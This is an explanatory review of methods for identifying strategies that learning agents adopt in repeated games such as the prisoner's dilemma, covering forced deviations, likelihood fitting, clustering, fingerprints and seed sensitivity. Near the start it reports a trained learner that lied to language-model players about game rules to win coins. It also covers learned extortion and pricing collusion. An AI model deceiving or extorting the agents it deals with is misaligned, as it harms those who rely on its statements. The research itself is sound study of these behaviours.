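An untrained model instructed to play tit-for-tat did well in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the other two games it cooperated less robustly than the trained agents. Knowing the rule is apparently not enough when a player also has to decide what counts as defection.

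Piche and colleagues also froze some agents and trained a new, selfish learner against each, as Lerer and Peysakhovich had done in Coins. In Trust-and-Split, the learner facing an advantage-alignment agent ended up cooperating. The learner facing GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, learned to lie about which hand wins, claiming for example that scissors beat rock. The larger model often accepted this and gave up the coins. In a single run, a learner exploited GPT-5 nano in a similar way. Both targets were 2025 models using little reasoning, so newer or more careful models might not accept such false claims.

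Some of the partners in these experiments were more unfamiliar than others.

| Partner | Study | Had the agent trained with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners and older learning algorithms | Foerster and colleagues | Yes, both sides learned during the test |
| Always cooperate and always defect | Piche and colleagues | No |
| Model instructed to play tit-for-tat | Piche and colleagues | No |
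| Separately trained cooperators and defectors | Piche and colleagues | No |
| Advantage-alignment agent from the same run | Piche and colleagues | Yes |
| New learner facing the frozen agent | Piche and colleagues | No |

Piche and colleagues only paired learned agents that shared a seed number, so an advantage-alignment agent never met one from another run. The study therefore has no payoffs between runs to compare with those within a run. That comparison matters because agents in the pricing results failed with partners from other runs of the same method. The separately trained partners also all started from the same Qwen model, so they probably communicated in much the same way. A partner built on another language model would be a harder test.

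### Training against random memory-one partners

If agents rely too much on one partner's habits, an obvious remedy is to train them with many partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) did this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents scored 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited.

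Each learning agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one player whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The agents had no label identifying their opponent's type, so they had to infer it from the moves. A small recurrent network let them use the whole history of the game.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard policy gradient method. The other, predictive policy improvement, works in a loop:

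1. Train a network to predict the moves, observations and rewards in recorded games. It starts with 200,000 games between random memory-one players.
2. In a new game, use the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value Q of each possible move.
3. Choose each move with a probability proportional to p × exp(βQ), where p is the probability the network predicted for that move and β is a small constant.
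4. Add the new games to the records and train the network again.

With either method, the learners learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten seeds. Unlike LOLA agents, they had no built-in assumption about how their partners learn.

Two ablations tested the explanation. In one, the learners played only each other. In the other, they still met the random players but received each player's probabilities in advance, along with a signal when the partner was another learner. Both changes led to mutual defection, so varied partners were not enough, and the agents also had to identify their partners during play. For predictive policy improvement, the first ablation also removed the memory-one players from the initial recordings, so it changed two things. A2C, which had no such recordings, still ended in mutual defection.

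This is surprising because an agent has little reason to cooperate with the random players. When an agent always cooperates, a memory-one player's long-run cooperation rate is p_DC/(1 − p_CC + p_DC), where the subscripts list that player's own move first. When the agent always defects, the rate is p_DD/(1 − p_CD + p_DD). Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 each round, and each cooperative move by the partner raises it by 2, so constant cooperation beats constant defection only if the first rate exceeds the second by more than 1/2. That holds for about 7% of random players. Weis and colleagues saw agents defect heavily once they recognized a partner that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

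Their explanation has three stages, which they tested separately. They first trained an agent only against random memory-one players. When it faced particular fixed strategies, it found the best reply to each within a single game.

They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, taking the larger share of the gains. It earned about 0.9 a round with predictive policy improvement and 1.25 with A2C. When the new agent earned 1.25, the frozen agent could have earned at most 0.5, half of what it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

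Finally, they trained two such extortionists against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation by trying to extort it, first within games and then as training continued. The A2C pairs were less stable, and some later went back to defecting.

The second stage also shows that quick adaptation is different from reciprocity. The frozen agent would do well in a test against fixed bots because it soon plays the best reply to each. But an agent that always plays the best reply accepts any terms better than mutual defection, so a partner can extort it. A partner trained against the frozen agent exploited this weakness. The agent Weis and colleagues froze had never trained with other learners, though, so the experiment doesn't establish how easily a partner could extort the final, cooperative agents.

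The fixed strategies in the first stage were only partly unfamiliar to the agent, because memory-one strategies such as tit-for-tat belong to the same family as its training partners. An exact copy of tit-for-tat would almost never appear in training, and only about one random player in 100,000 has all five probabilities within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's. But the agent had practised estimating the five probabilities that define any memory-one partner.

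A two-strikes grim trigger falls outside this family. It keeps cooperating after one defection but punishes permanently after a second. Suppose an agent assumes the bot is a random memory-one player. When the bot cooperates after the first defection, the agent's expected probability that it tolerates exploitation rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and defecting again looks attractive. With the payoffs used by Weis and colleagues, an agent that defects in every round finishes with 4 points, compared with 100 for steady cooperation.

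## Inferring which strategy a trained agent follows

Weis and colleagues trained agents that had to infer a partner's strategy from its moves. Researchers face the same problem when they want to say that a trained agent "plays tit-for-tat". Several strategies can fit the same record, and the label implies how the agent would reply in situations it may never have reached. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes experiments in which people built models of recorded prisoner's dilemma games. When several strategies fitted equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes. Someone reading a cooperative record may be just as inclined to infer reciprocity.

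### Counting replies

A researcher can estimate the five memory-one probabilities by grouping rounds by the outcome of the previous round and calculating how often the agent cooperated in each group. *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heller and Tubul, 2023), a study of human players, gives the example of someone who cooperates in 8 of 20 rounds after CD, for an estimate of 0.4. The standard error is 0.11, so the true probability could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Even if an agent defects all ten times after CD, its probability of cooperating there could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

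When two copies of an agent always cooperate with each other, the outcomes CD, DC and DD never occur, so the agent's probability of cooperating after each of them remains unknown however many games the copies play.

Missing outcomes are common among people too. In Heller and Tubul's data, 32% of players had not met all four outcomes. Heller and Tubul filled each gap with the player's overall cooperation rate, which can be badly wrong for a reciprocator. A tit-for-tat agent that has met only its own copy would get the values 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, the same as always cooperate. If it instead plays ten rounds against a constant defector, it cooperates only in the first round. Its overall rate of 0.1 then fills the gaps for CC and DC, and the estimate becomes 1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, which is close to always defect after the first round. It is safer to leave the gaps blank until other partners have produced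 the missing outcomes.

Counting also assumes that only the previous round matters. Suppose a partner defects in rounds 3 and 6 against a two-strikes grim-trigger agent. The agent cooperates after the first defection and defects after the second, so its estimated probability of cooperating after CD is 1/2. A generous tit-for-tat agent that forgives half of all defections would have the same estimate on average. Comparing early replies with late ones would help distinguish them.

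### Forcing a deviation

The tester can fill the gaps by forcing a deviation. They override one player's move in the middle of a cooperative game, then let both players continue and watch their replies. The table shows how five agents respond to a partner that defects once, in round 3.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Partner's moves* | C | C | D | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C |
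| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D |
| Two-round punisher | C | C | C | D | D |
| Defects every fourth round | C | C | C | D | C |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger behave the same until round 5. The two-round punisher, which defects twice after its partner defects and then cooperates again, looks like grim trigger until round 6. A single defection by the partner cannot distinguish win-stay lose-shift from grim trigger, but a second one in round 4 would, because win-stay lose-shift would then cooperate in round 5.

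The last agent in the table ignores its partner and reacts only to the round number, yet its record matches tit-for-tat's exactly. The tester can tell the two apart by playing the same game without the forced defection, or by moving the defection to round 2. If the defection is moved, tit-for-tat would retaliate in round 3, while the other agent would still defect in round 4.

Forcing only the partner's moves may not produce every outcome. An agent that never defects will never reach DC or DD unless the tester overrides the agent's own move. With a neural network, the forced move has to appear in the network's input as the agent's last move. Otherwise, the network may respond as if the agent had made the move it originally chose.

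Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used forced deviations to study pairs of Q-learning sellers. Each seller chose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' previous prices. After training, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. The researchers repeated this test in 1,000 training sessions.

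The other seller usually responded to the forced price cut by lowering its own price. Prices then rose gradually, in most cases returning to their earlier level after five to seven periods. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, the other seller cut its price by about 13% whatever the size of the forced cut. The punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the deviating seller 3–4% of its discounted profits. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, although a tester who watched for only two or three periods might have mistaken this pattern for it. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* nevertheless uses "grim-trigger strategies" for what earlier studies of pricing algorithms found, so the label can mean different things in different papers.

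A price war after a forced cut is not conclusive evidence of reciprocity. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) analysed the same learning method with just two prices and showed that strategies without a reward–punishment scheme can produce the same price pattern. Calvano and colleagues had argued that the return to the old prices was not merely mechanical, because after a small forced cut both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them. But in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that price wars also follow forced price increases. Retaliation against defection cannot explain these price wars, because a rival gains from a price increase.

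Testers can use this control in the prisoner's dilemma by starting from mutual defection and forcing the partner to cooperate once. A tit-for-tat agent then cooperates once in reply, while a grim-trigger agent keeps defecting. An agent that became less cooperative after any unexpected move would fail this test, even if it had seemed to punish defection correctly.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* points out that pricing algorithms can learn to punish themselves. A seller that has cut its price may keep it low because of its own previous move, whatever its rival does. The joint record then looks like punishment by the rival. A tester can avoid this error by forcing the partner to defect and examining only the moves of the agent under test. If those moves depend only on the agent's own past, they will not change. The paper also proposes a test that does not require naming the strategy. The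 test holds one seller's strategy fixed and trains the other seller to exploit it, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich did in Coins.

### Fitting a list of candidate strategies

Real records contain mistakes and random moves, so an agent rarely matches a simple rule perfectly. Economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the strategy frequency estimation method in 2011 to deal with this. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that every player follows one of them, except for occasional errors. If n of player i's N moves differ from what strategy k prescribes, the likelihood of the record under that strategy is

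Lᵢₖ = (1 − ε)^(N − n) × ε^n

where ε is the error rate. A computer then finds the error rate and the shares φₖ of players following each strategy that make the whole data set most likely. It does this by maximizing the product over all players of Σₖ φₖLᵢₖ.

The next table applies the formula to two possible replies to the partner sequence C C D C C, with an error rate of 5%.

| Candidate | Errors if the agent plays C C C D C | Likelihood | Errors if the agent plays C C C D D | Likelihood |
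|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0.774 | 1 | 0.041 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.774 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.774 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0.041 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Always defect | 4 | 0.000006 | 3 | 0.0001 |

The reply C C C D C is 19 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under grim trigger. If all five candidates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent plays tit-for-tat would be 86% after this reply. After the reply C C C D D, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift would each have a probability of 49%.

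Adding 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation at the start would multiply the likelihoods of the four cooperative candidates by the same factor, so their ratios would not change. Running the forced-defection game three times would raise the ratio from 19 to 6,859, but only if errors occurred independently in each game. A deterministic agent makes the same moves whenever it meets the same sequence, so repeating the game adds no evidence, and multiplying the likelihoods overstates the certainty.

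*Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) extends the method to remove its assumption that all players make errors at the same rate. That assumption is doubtful for a mixed group of trained agents, since some may have settled on nearly fixed replies while others still choose at random.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, checked the method against strategies that people had specified themselves. The method recovered these strategies fairly well from round-by-round choices. Most people had chosen always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so a short list covered most of the true strategies. A short list may not cover the strategies of trained agents as well.

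When the true strategy is missing from the list, the method still assigns the agent to a listed strategy, because the shares have to add up to 1. The wrong strategy can fit perfectly. For example, tit-for-two-tats replies C C C C C to the partner sequence above, exactly as always-cooperate would.

In other cases, the error rate hides a difference between the agent's strategy and the candidate strategies. Suppose an agent that forgives half of all defections plays 20 five-round games against the same sequence and retaliates in ten of them. Tit-for-tat and always cooperate would each mispredict ten of its 100 moves. That 10% error rate seems tolerable, but all the errors are in round 4, the only round that shows how the agent replies to defection. Researchers should therefore check where the errors occur as well as how many there are.

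Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, applied the method to Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. When the same two learners played each other throughout training, they often learned tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift, and rarely grim trigger. Some learned a strategy new to the literature, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

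A conventional list of candidates would have predicted that strategy badly. Once the alternation starts, tit-for-tat and grim trigger predict every move wrongly, while always cooperate, always defect and win-stay lose-shift are each right half the time. Even the best candidate would therefore have an error rate near 50%, which is a clear sign that the list is missing a strategy.

Kasberger and colleagues' results also depended on who trained with whom. When the learners changed partners within larger groups, the new strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. Even if the method labels each agent correctly, it is therefore too broad to conclude that Q-learners play win-stay lose-shift.

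### Clustering without a list

Clustering avoids the need to choose candidate strategies in advance. Heller and Tubul represented each human player as a point whose coordinates are the five estimated memory-one probabilities. They then used k-means, a standard algorithm that works as follows:

1. Choose the number of clusters, k, and pick k starting centres from the data.
2. Assign each player to the nearest centre.
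3. Move each centre to the average of its players.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Because the result can depend on the starting centres, Heller and Tubul ran the algorithm 300 times and kept the best solution. Their data covered 145,802 choices by 1,734 people in 32 experimental treatments. They settled on five clusters, each close to a familiar strategy but consistently different from it in some ways.

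| Closest strategy | Share of players | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 30% | Slightly more cooperation after the player's own cooperation |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | Sometimes repeats its own last move instead of copying the partner's |
| Tit-for-tat, defecting first | 20% | Same as for tit-for-tat |
| Grim trigger | 20% | Sometimes defects in the first round or forgives a defection |
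| Always cooperate | 5% | Somewhat less cooperation after either player defected |

To measure how much these differences matter, Heller and Tubul compared models on a scale where 0% is as good as a coin toss and 100% is the best that any memory-one description of each player could do. The five clusters scored 85.3%, compared with 77.8% for the corresponding five pure strategies with random errors and 81% for all 32 deterministic memory-one strategies with errors. Some of what looks like random error is therefore a regular part of how people play.

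Han and colleagues measure persistence, the tendency to repeat one's own last move. Persistence changes how a player responds after the two players have made different moves, but the label "tit-for-tat" leaves it out.

Researchers have also disagreed about what these data show. According to Heller and Tubul, Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that most participants who did not always defect used pure strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Backhaus and Breitmoser concluded that these participants cooperated after both players had cooperated, defected after both had defected, and cooperated about 35% of the time after only one had cooperated. The two pairs of researchers started from different sets of possible strategies.

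An agent that follows this 35% rule exactly and cooperates in the first round has a squared distance of 0.245 from grim trigger and 0.545 from tit-for-tat, so a nearest-neighbour label would be grim trigger. Yet after the partner has defected once and returned to cooperation, the agent has at least a 35% chance of cooperating in each round, while grim trigger would never cooperate again. The coordinates are more informative than the label, and a researcher can report both.

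For trained agents, missing outcomes are a more serious problem than the choice of k. If 50 agents have met only their own copies and always cooperated, filling the gaps as Heller and Tubul do puts all 50 at the same point. The algorithm would return a single cluster of unconditional cooperators, even if half the agents would retaliate against a defector. Before clustering, the tester has to play the agents against partners that produce all four outcomes. Clustering also needs a sizeable group of agents, whereas counting and forced deviations work with one.

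### Fingerprints

A fingerprint describes a strategy by its payoffs against a family of partners. In Daniel Ashlock and Eun-Youn Kim's version, the partner is usually a noisy form of tit-for-tat. In each round, it cooperates with probability x, defects with probability y and otherwise copies the agent's last move. The fingerprint is the agent's long-run average payoff as a function of x and y, which can be plotted as a shaded map.

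A short calculation gives the payoffs for simple strategies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an unconditional cooperator earns 3(1 − y) and a constant defector earns 1 + 4x. Tit-for-tat earns 1 + 3m − m², where m = x/(x + y) is the long-run probability that each player cooperates. The table gives three points on the map.

| Strategy | x = 0.1, y = 0.1 | x = 0.1, y = 0.2 | x = 0.2, y = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
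| Always cooperate | 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| Always defect | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.89 | 2.56 |
| Grim trigger | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.25 | 2.05 | 2.46 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift earn the same payoff where x and y are equal, but different payoffs at the other two points. A neural network has no formula to work from, so the tester runs long matches at many values of x and y and records the average payoffs. The method doesn't require a list of candidate strategies or an assumption about how far back the agent's memory goes. Two agents with clearly different fingerprints must be following different strategies.

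Agents with the same fingerprint can follow different strategies. Grim trigger and always defect have identical fingerprints wherever y is above zero, because the partner eventually defects, the grim-trigger agent never cooperates again, and the long-run average ignores the earlier rounds. In a match of 50 rounds, the two would differ greatly, so a tester interested in short games should use short matches or examine the opening rounds separately. Long averages also hide whether an agent's behavior depends on the round number. An agent that plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds and then always defects has the same fingerprint as one that defects from the start.

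### Reading the policy

Researchers with access to the agent itself may not need to infer its strategy from its moves. A Q-learner's table gives its preferred move in every situation. The next example shows the exact values for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 whose partner plays the one-round form of grim trigger.

| Previous outcome | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Preferred move |
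|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 30 | 14 | C |
| CD | 9 | 10 | D |
| DC | 9 | 10 | D |
| DD | 9 | 10 | D |

The last column shows that this agent also follows grim trigger. However, its preferred action leads by 16 points after CC and by only 1 point after the other outcomes. If training had overestimated the value of cooperating after DC by slightly more than 1 point, the agent would look like tit-for-tat. Such an error is plausible because a cooperating pair reaches DC only when one of the agents explores. The tit-for-tat label would correctly describe what the agent does after DC, but that behavior might be an accident of training.

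One check is to count how often training updated each entry. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, random exploration alone updated each entry about 20 times on average, leaving the starting value with a weight of about 3%.

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) follows 1,000 pairs of simulated Q-learners from random starting values and plots the fraction in each of three equilibria over time: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. The learners keep exploring at a rate of 1%, so grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift could be hard to tell apart from a short record of their moves. Full access to the learners' Q-tables makes the distinction clear, because the two strategies differ in the entry for DD (mutual defection).

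Larger tables record the complete strategy but are hard to describe. Each seller in Calvano and colleagues' study had a reply for 225 combinations of previous prices. These replies varied so much between sessions that averaging them produced an almost flat function that showed no recognizable strategy. The researchers drew a graph for each pair of sellers, with a point for every combination of prices and an arrow to the combination that would follow. In 92% of sessions, following the arrows from any point eventually led back to the pair's usual prices.

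The graph supports a stronger claim than the forced price cuts did, because it covers every possible starting point, including those where both sellers have deviated. But it only describes how these two sellers behave together. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that a seller that returns to high prices with its training partner may not do so with one it didn't train with.

### What the agent can observe

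An agent's inputs limit which strategies it can learn, and sometimes make the learned strategy easy to identify. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained a group of Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent saw the last move of all the others, picked one of them as a partner and played the game once with it. Each agent was trained to maximize its own reward, which came only from the game.

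Each agent chose its move using a small neural network whose only input was the partner's last move, so the network was equivalent to a table with two entries. An agent could always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last move or do the opposite. Querying the network once with each possible input was enough to identify the strategy.

Across 14 runs, the agents first learned to defect. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at finding cooperative partners, whom they exploited. Retaliation began to spread at around 5,000 episodes. By 15,000, most agents copied their partner's last move, and most encounters ended in mutual cooperation. Agents that met at random learned only to defect.

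Anastassacos and colleagues call the most common strategy tit-for-tat, but it differs from the two-player version because the partner's last move may have been against someone else. If an agent has just punished a defector, its next partner sees only a defection and may punish it in turn. Anastassacos and colleagues note that punishing a defector also makes an agent less likely to be chosen in the next round, which helps explain why unconditional cooperators earned the most in some phases. The agents were responding to reputation, as in Baker's tests of indirect reciprocity.

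The result also provides little evidence about whether such agents would prefer tit-for-tat to other forms of reciprocity. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift both depend on the player's own last move, which these agents could not see. Of the four strategies available to them, only tit-for-tat rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

An agent with more inputs can follow more strategies and is easier to mislabel. The neural networks that Harper and colleagues trained for tournaments have the round number as one of their inputs, so they can answer the same defection differently in rounds 10 and 150. A table of four reply rates would average the two responses and could make a fixed rule look random. Testers can check for this by holding the recent moves constant and changing only the round number.

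### Extracting a machine from a recurrent network

A recurrent network, which updates an internal memory after every round, is harder to read. Its memory is a list of numbers that can take a vast range of values, but the network may use them to store only a few distinctions. A finite state machine can make those distinctions visible. One way to extract it is the following:

1. Play the network against varied partners and record its internal memory after every round.
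2. Group similar memories, treating each group as one state.
3. Record the move the network makes in each state, and which state follows each possible outcome.
4. Merge states that lead to the same moves whatever the partner does.
5. Test the machine's predictions in new matches with different partners.

Tit-for-tat should produce two states, one for each possible next move. A two-strikes grim trigger needs three, for no defections, one defection and permanent punishment. The third state reveals a rule that a memory-one estimate could mistake for random forgiveness. An agent that counts rounds would produce a long chain of states, with a new one each round even when the partner always makes the same move.

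High overall accuracy in step 5 may mean little. If 980 of 1,000 test moves follow CC, a machine that always cooperates will agree with a tit-for-tat agent at least 98% of the time. It is therefore better to report accuracy separately for each previous outcome and to include partners that defect several times in a row. An inferred machine can represent only the memories that the recorded matches produced. Without a known limit on the number of states, no finite set of matches can prove it complete.

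Harper and colleagues avoided extraction by training finite state machines directly. The machines' rules are exactly readable but still need some interpretation. One successful machine has 16 states, two of which it never uses, and the others don't correspond to any single named strategy. Listing such a policy's replies to particular sequences of moves describes it more accurately than calling it a variant of tit-for-tat.

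## Sensitivity to random seeds and hyperparameters

A label such as tit-for-tat describes one trained agent. The same training method may produce an agent that always defects if researchers run it with another seed. The outcome can also depend on hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration.

### How one method ends in different strategies

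The repeated prisoner's dilemma has several equilibria, and learning can converge to more than one of them. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists three equilibria for two copies of a Q-learner with one round of memory: always defect, the one-round form of grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift.

Agents that estimate the value of their actions accurately should not settle on tit-for-tat. Suppose a tit-for-tat player has just cooperated while its tit-for-tat partner defected. The partner will cooperate next. If the player retaliates, its payoffs will alternate between 5 and 0, whereas forgiving the defection and cooperating earns 3 in every round. Forgiving is worth more if the discount factor δ is above 2/3, so a patient learner should abandon tit-for-tat. If δ is below 2/3, defecting against a tit-for-tat partner earns more than cooperating from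 the start. Training can still end at tit-for-tat when the agents rarely reach these situations and so never correct their estimates.

A single initial Q-value can determine which equilibrium the learners reach. In one example game, each player receives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for exploiting a cooperator and −0.2 for being exploited, with δ = 0.6. Two copies of a learner share one Q-table, never explore and begin by always defecting. Because the reward for mutual defection is 0, their Q-value for defecting after DD falls towards 0.

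- If their estimate for cooperating after DD started at 0.1, defecting eventually looks worse and both copies cooperate at the same moment. For a while they cooperate only after DD, a strategy called lose-shift, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers their estimate for defecting after CC until they prefer to keep cooperating, and from then on they play win-stay lose-shift. The proof requires that their estimate for cooperating after CC started between 0.94 and 2.5.
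- If their estimate for cooperating after DD started at −0.1, the estimate for defecting never sinks that far, and they defect forever.

A neural network's starting estimates depend on the seed because its initial weights are random. Learners with separate tables are also unlikely to try cooperating at the same time, so whichever tries it first earns −0.2 and learns not to cooperate.

When both players are learning, small early differences can also grow. With Baker's payoffs, cooperating earns an agent more than defecting against a partner that reacts only to the last move if the partner's degree of reciprocity is above 1/2. If the partner has reached 0.55 by chance, the agent learns to cooperate and the partner continues to have cooperation to reward, whereas at 0.45 the agent learns to defect and the partner soon has none.

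Exploration can destroy cooperation that the agents have already found. Suppose exploration causes two grim-trigger players to each make an unintended move in 0.5% of rounds. Their cooperation lasts about 100 rounds on average. It resumes only when both cooperate by mistake in the same round, which takes 40,000 rounds on average, so they cooperate in 0.25% of rounds. Two win-stay lose-shift players with the same error rate cooperate in 98% of rounds. With exploration switched off, both pairs would cooperate in every round if they started by cooperating. A tester therefore needs to state whether the agents were still exploring during the test.

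### Learning rate, discount and exploration in Q-learning

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* calculates which equilibria survive exploration, for a close relative of Q-learning. At an exploration rate of ε, an agent picks a random move with probability ε, so it makes the move it does not prefer with probability ε/2. When mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, win-stay lose-shift is stable if

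δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and S the payoff for being exploited. The table uses T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, as in the example above.

| Exploration rate ε | Discount factor needed for win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.50 |
| 0.1 | above 0.60 |
| 0.2 | above 0.73 |
| 0.3 | above 0.93 |
| 0.4 | impossible |

The payoffs matter just as much. Without exploration, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium only if δ exceeds the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator divided by the extra payoff from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. That ratio is 0.5 in the example, but it is 1 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and in the prisoner's dilemmas used by Foerster and colleagues, by Baker, and by Weis and colleagues. Because δ cannot exceed 1, win-stay lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium in any of those games, so success rates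 from games with a smaller temptation do not carry over to them.

Grim trigger is stable only if the discount factor δ is neither too low nor too high. With 1% exploration in the example game, it is stable at δ = 0.98 but not at 0.99. A very patient agent does better by cooperating after mutual defection, on the small chance that its partner explores in the same round and restores cooperation. Many researchers would choose δ by habit, but changing it by 0.01 can remove one of the three equilibria.

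Even a stable equilibrium may be hard to reach. *Intrinsic fluctuations* first examines idealized learners that update without random noise, starting from 250 random sets of estimates. The share of starts that led to win-stay lose-shift peaked at 40–50%, and it reached that level only when the learning rate and the exploration rate were both low (below 0.1 was enough). Outside that range, more than half led to always defect. With a learning rate of 1, at most one start in 64 led to win-stay lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, discount or exploration rate.

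Random noise considerably raised the share of runs that reached win-stay lose-shift, to over 80% of 1,000 runs when the learners updated from batches of a few thousand actual rounds. That share kept rising during training, while the shares of the other two strategies rose and then fell, perhaps because noise dislodges them more easily. Learning took on the order of 100,000 rounds, compared with a million for learners that updated after every round. Stopping earlier would have given a lower success rate from the same runs, so experimenters should fix the stopping point in advance.

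None of these percentages is the share of runs in which agents reciprocate. Win-stay lose-shift scores 0 on Han and colleagues' reciprocity contrast and cooperates every other round with a partner that always defects.

### Look-ahead and parameterization in shaping methods

Shaping methods, which account for the partner's learning, make cooperation more likely but add settings of their own. In LOLA, Foerster and colleagues change the agent's parameters θ₁ at each step by

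α [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂]

V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to each player's parameters. The term before the plus sign is ordinary independent learning. The rest measures how the agent's policy would alter the partner's next learning step, weighted by how that step would affect the agent's return. The look-ahead rate η is the step size the agent expects its partner to use. If η is close to 0, the update is almost entirely independent learning, and the agents should learn to defect.

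*COLA* (2022) shows that the look-ahead rate can affect whether agents learn to reciprocate. It introduces a method that makes two shaping agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and compares it with earlier methods in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, every method ended in mutual defection. At 1.0, LOLA and a variant called SOS learned tit-for-tat, COLA learned a noisier version of it, and competitive gradient descent still defected.

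*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) varies the look-ahead rate, the learning rate a LOLA agent assumes for its partner, with 100 runs at each of seven values. It uses a related game whose players can see each other's policies. The agents defected when the assumed rate was far below their partner's actual rate. They cooperated most reliably, almost always, when it was about three times the actual rate.

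How a policy is parameterized can matter as much as the look-ahead rate. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* tests LOLA with three forms of memory-one policy, using 20 runs for each condition. The first is a table of five numbers that determine the cooperation probabilities, the second is a neural network, and the third is a table whose numbers pass through an invertible transformation before they become probabilities. The third can express exactly the same strategies as the first, but a learning step of the same size moves the policy in a different direction.

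The experiments also vary a cooperation factor f between 1 and 2. Each player receives f/2 for every cooperator, itself included, and loses 1 if it cooperates. At f = 1.33, the incentives match those in Foerster and colleagues' original game. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 − f/2 and raises its partner's by f/2. If the partner reacts only to the last move, cooperating is worthwhile when the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds (2 − f)/f. The partner must therefore reciprocate more strongly when f is low.

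Tuned LOLA always found tit-for-tat with the plain table but never with the transformed one, where the agents ended up cooperating almost only after being exploited. With a neural network, the result depended on f. The next table shows those agents' average cooperation probabilities and the reciprocity contrast calculated from them.

| f | Reciprocity needed | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Reciprocity contrast |
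|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

POLA, which limits changes in behaviour rather than parameters, was far less sensitive. It learned tit-for-tat with both the plain table and the neural network, and was only somewhat less reliable with the transformed table. In a harder version, where recurrent networks received the whole history, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other over ten seeds and usually defected against a constant defector. LOLA agents sometimes learned to reciprocate but often learned to always defect.

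These success rates depend on how the researchers defined success. A run counted as finding tit-for-tat if the pair earned more than 80% of the best possible joint reward and each agent cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other defected. The researchers call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. At f = 1.33, an agent that always rewards cooperation but also cooperates 60% of the time after a defection would pass, even though its degree of reciprocity is only 0.4 and a partner would do better by always defecting. The paper's averages for each situation help because they don't depend on the thresholds.

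Foerster and colleagues also report tit-for-tat figures of 81.0% for LOLA with exact gradients and 66.4% for LOLA with gradients estimated from sampled games. These are not shares of the 50 runs, since 81.0% of 50 is 40.5. Independent learners scored about 20% on the same measure while earning almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection.

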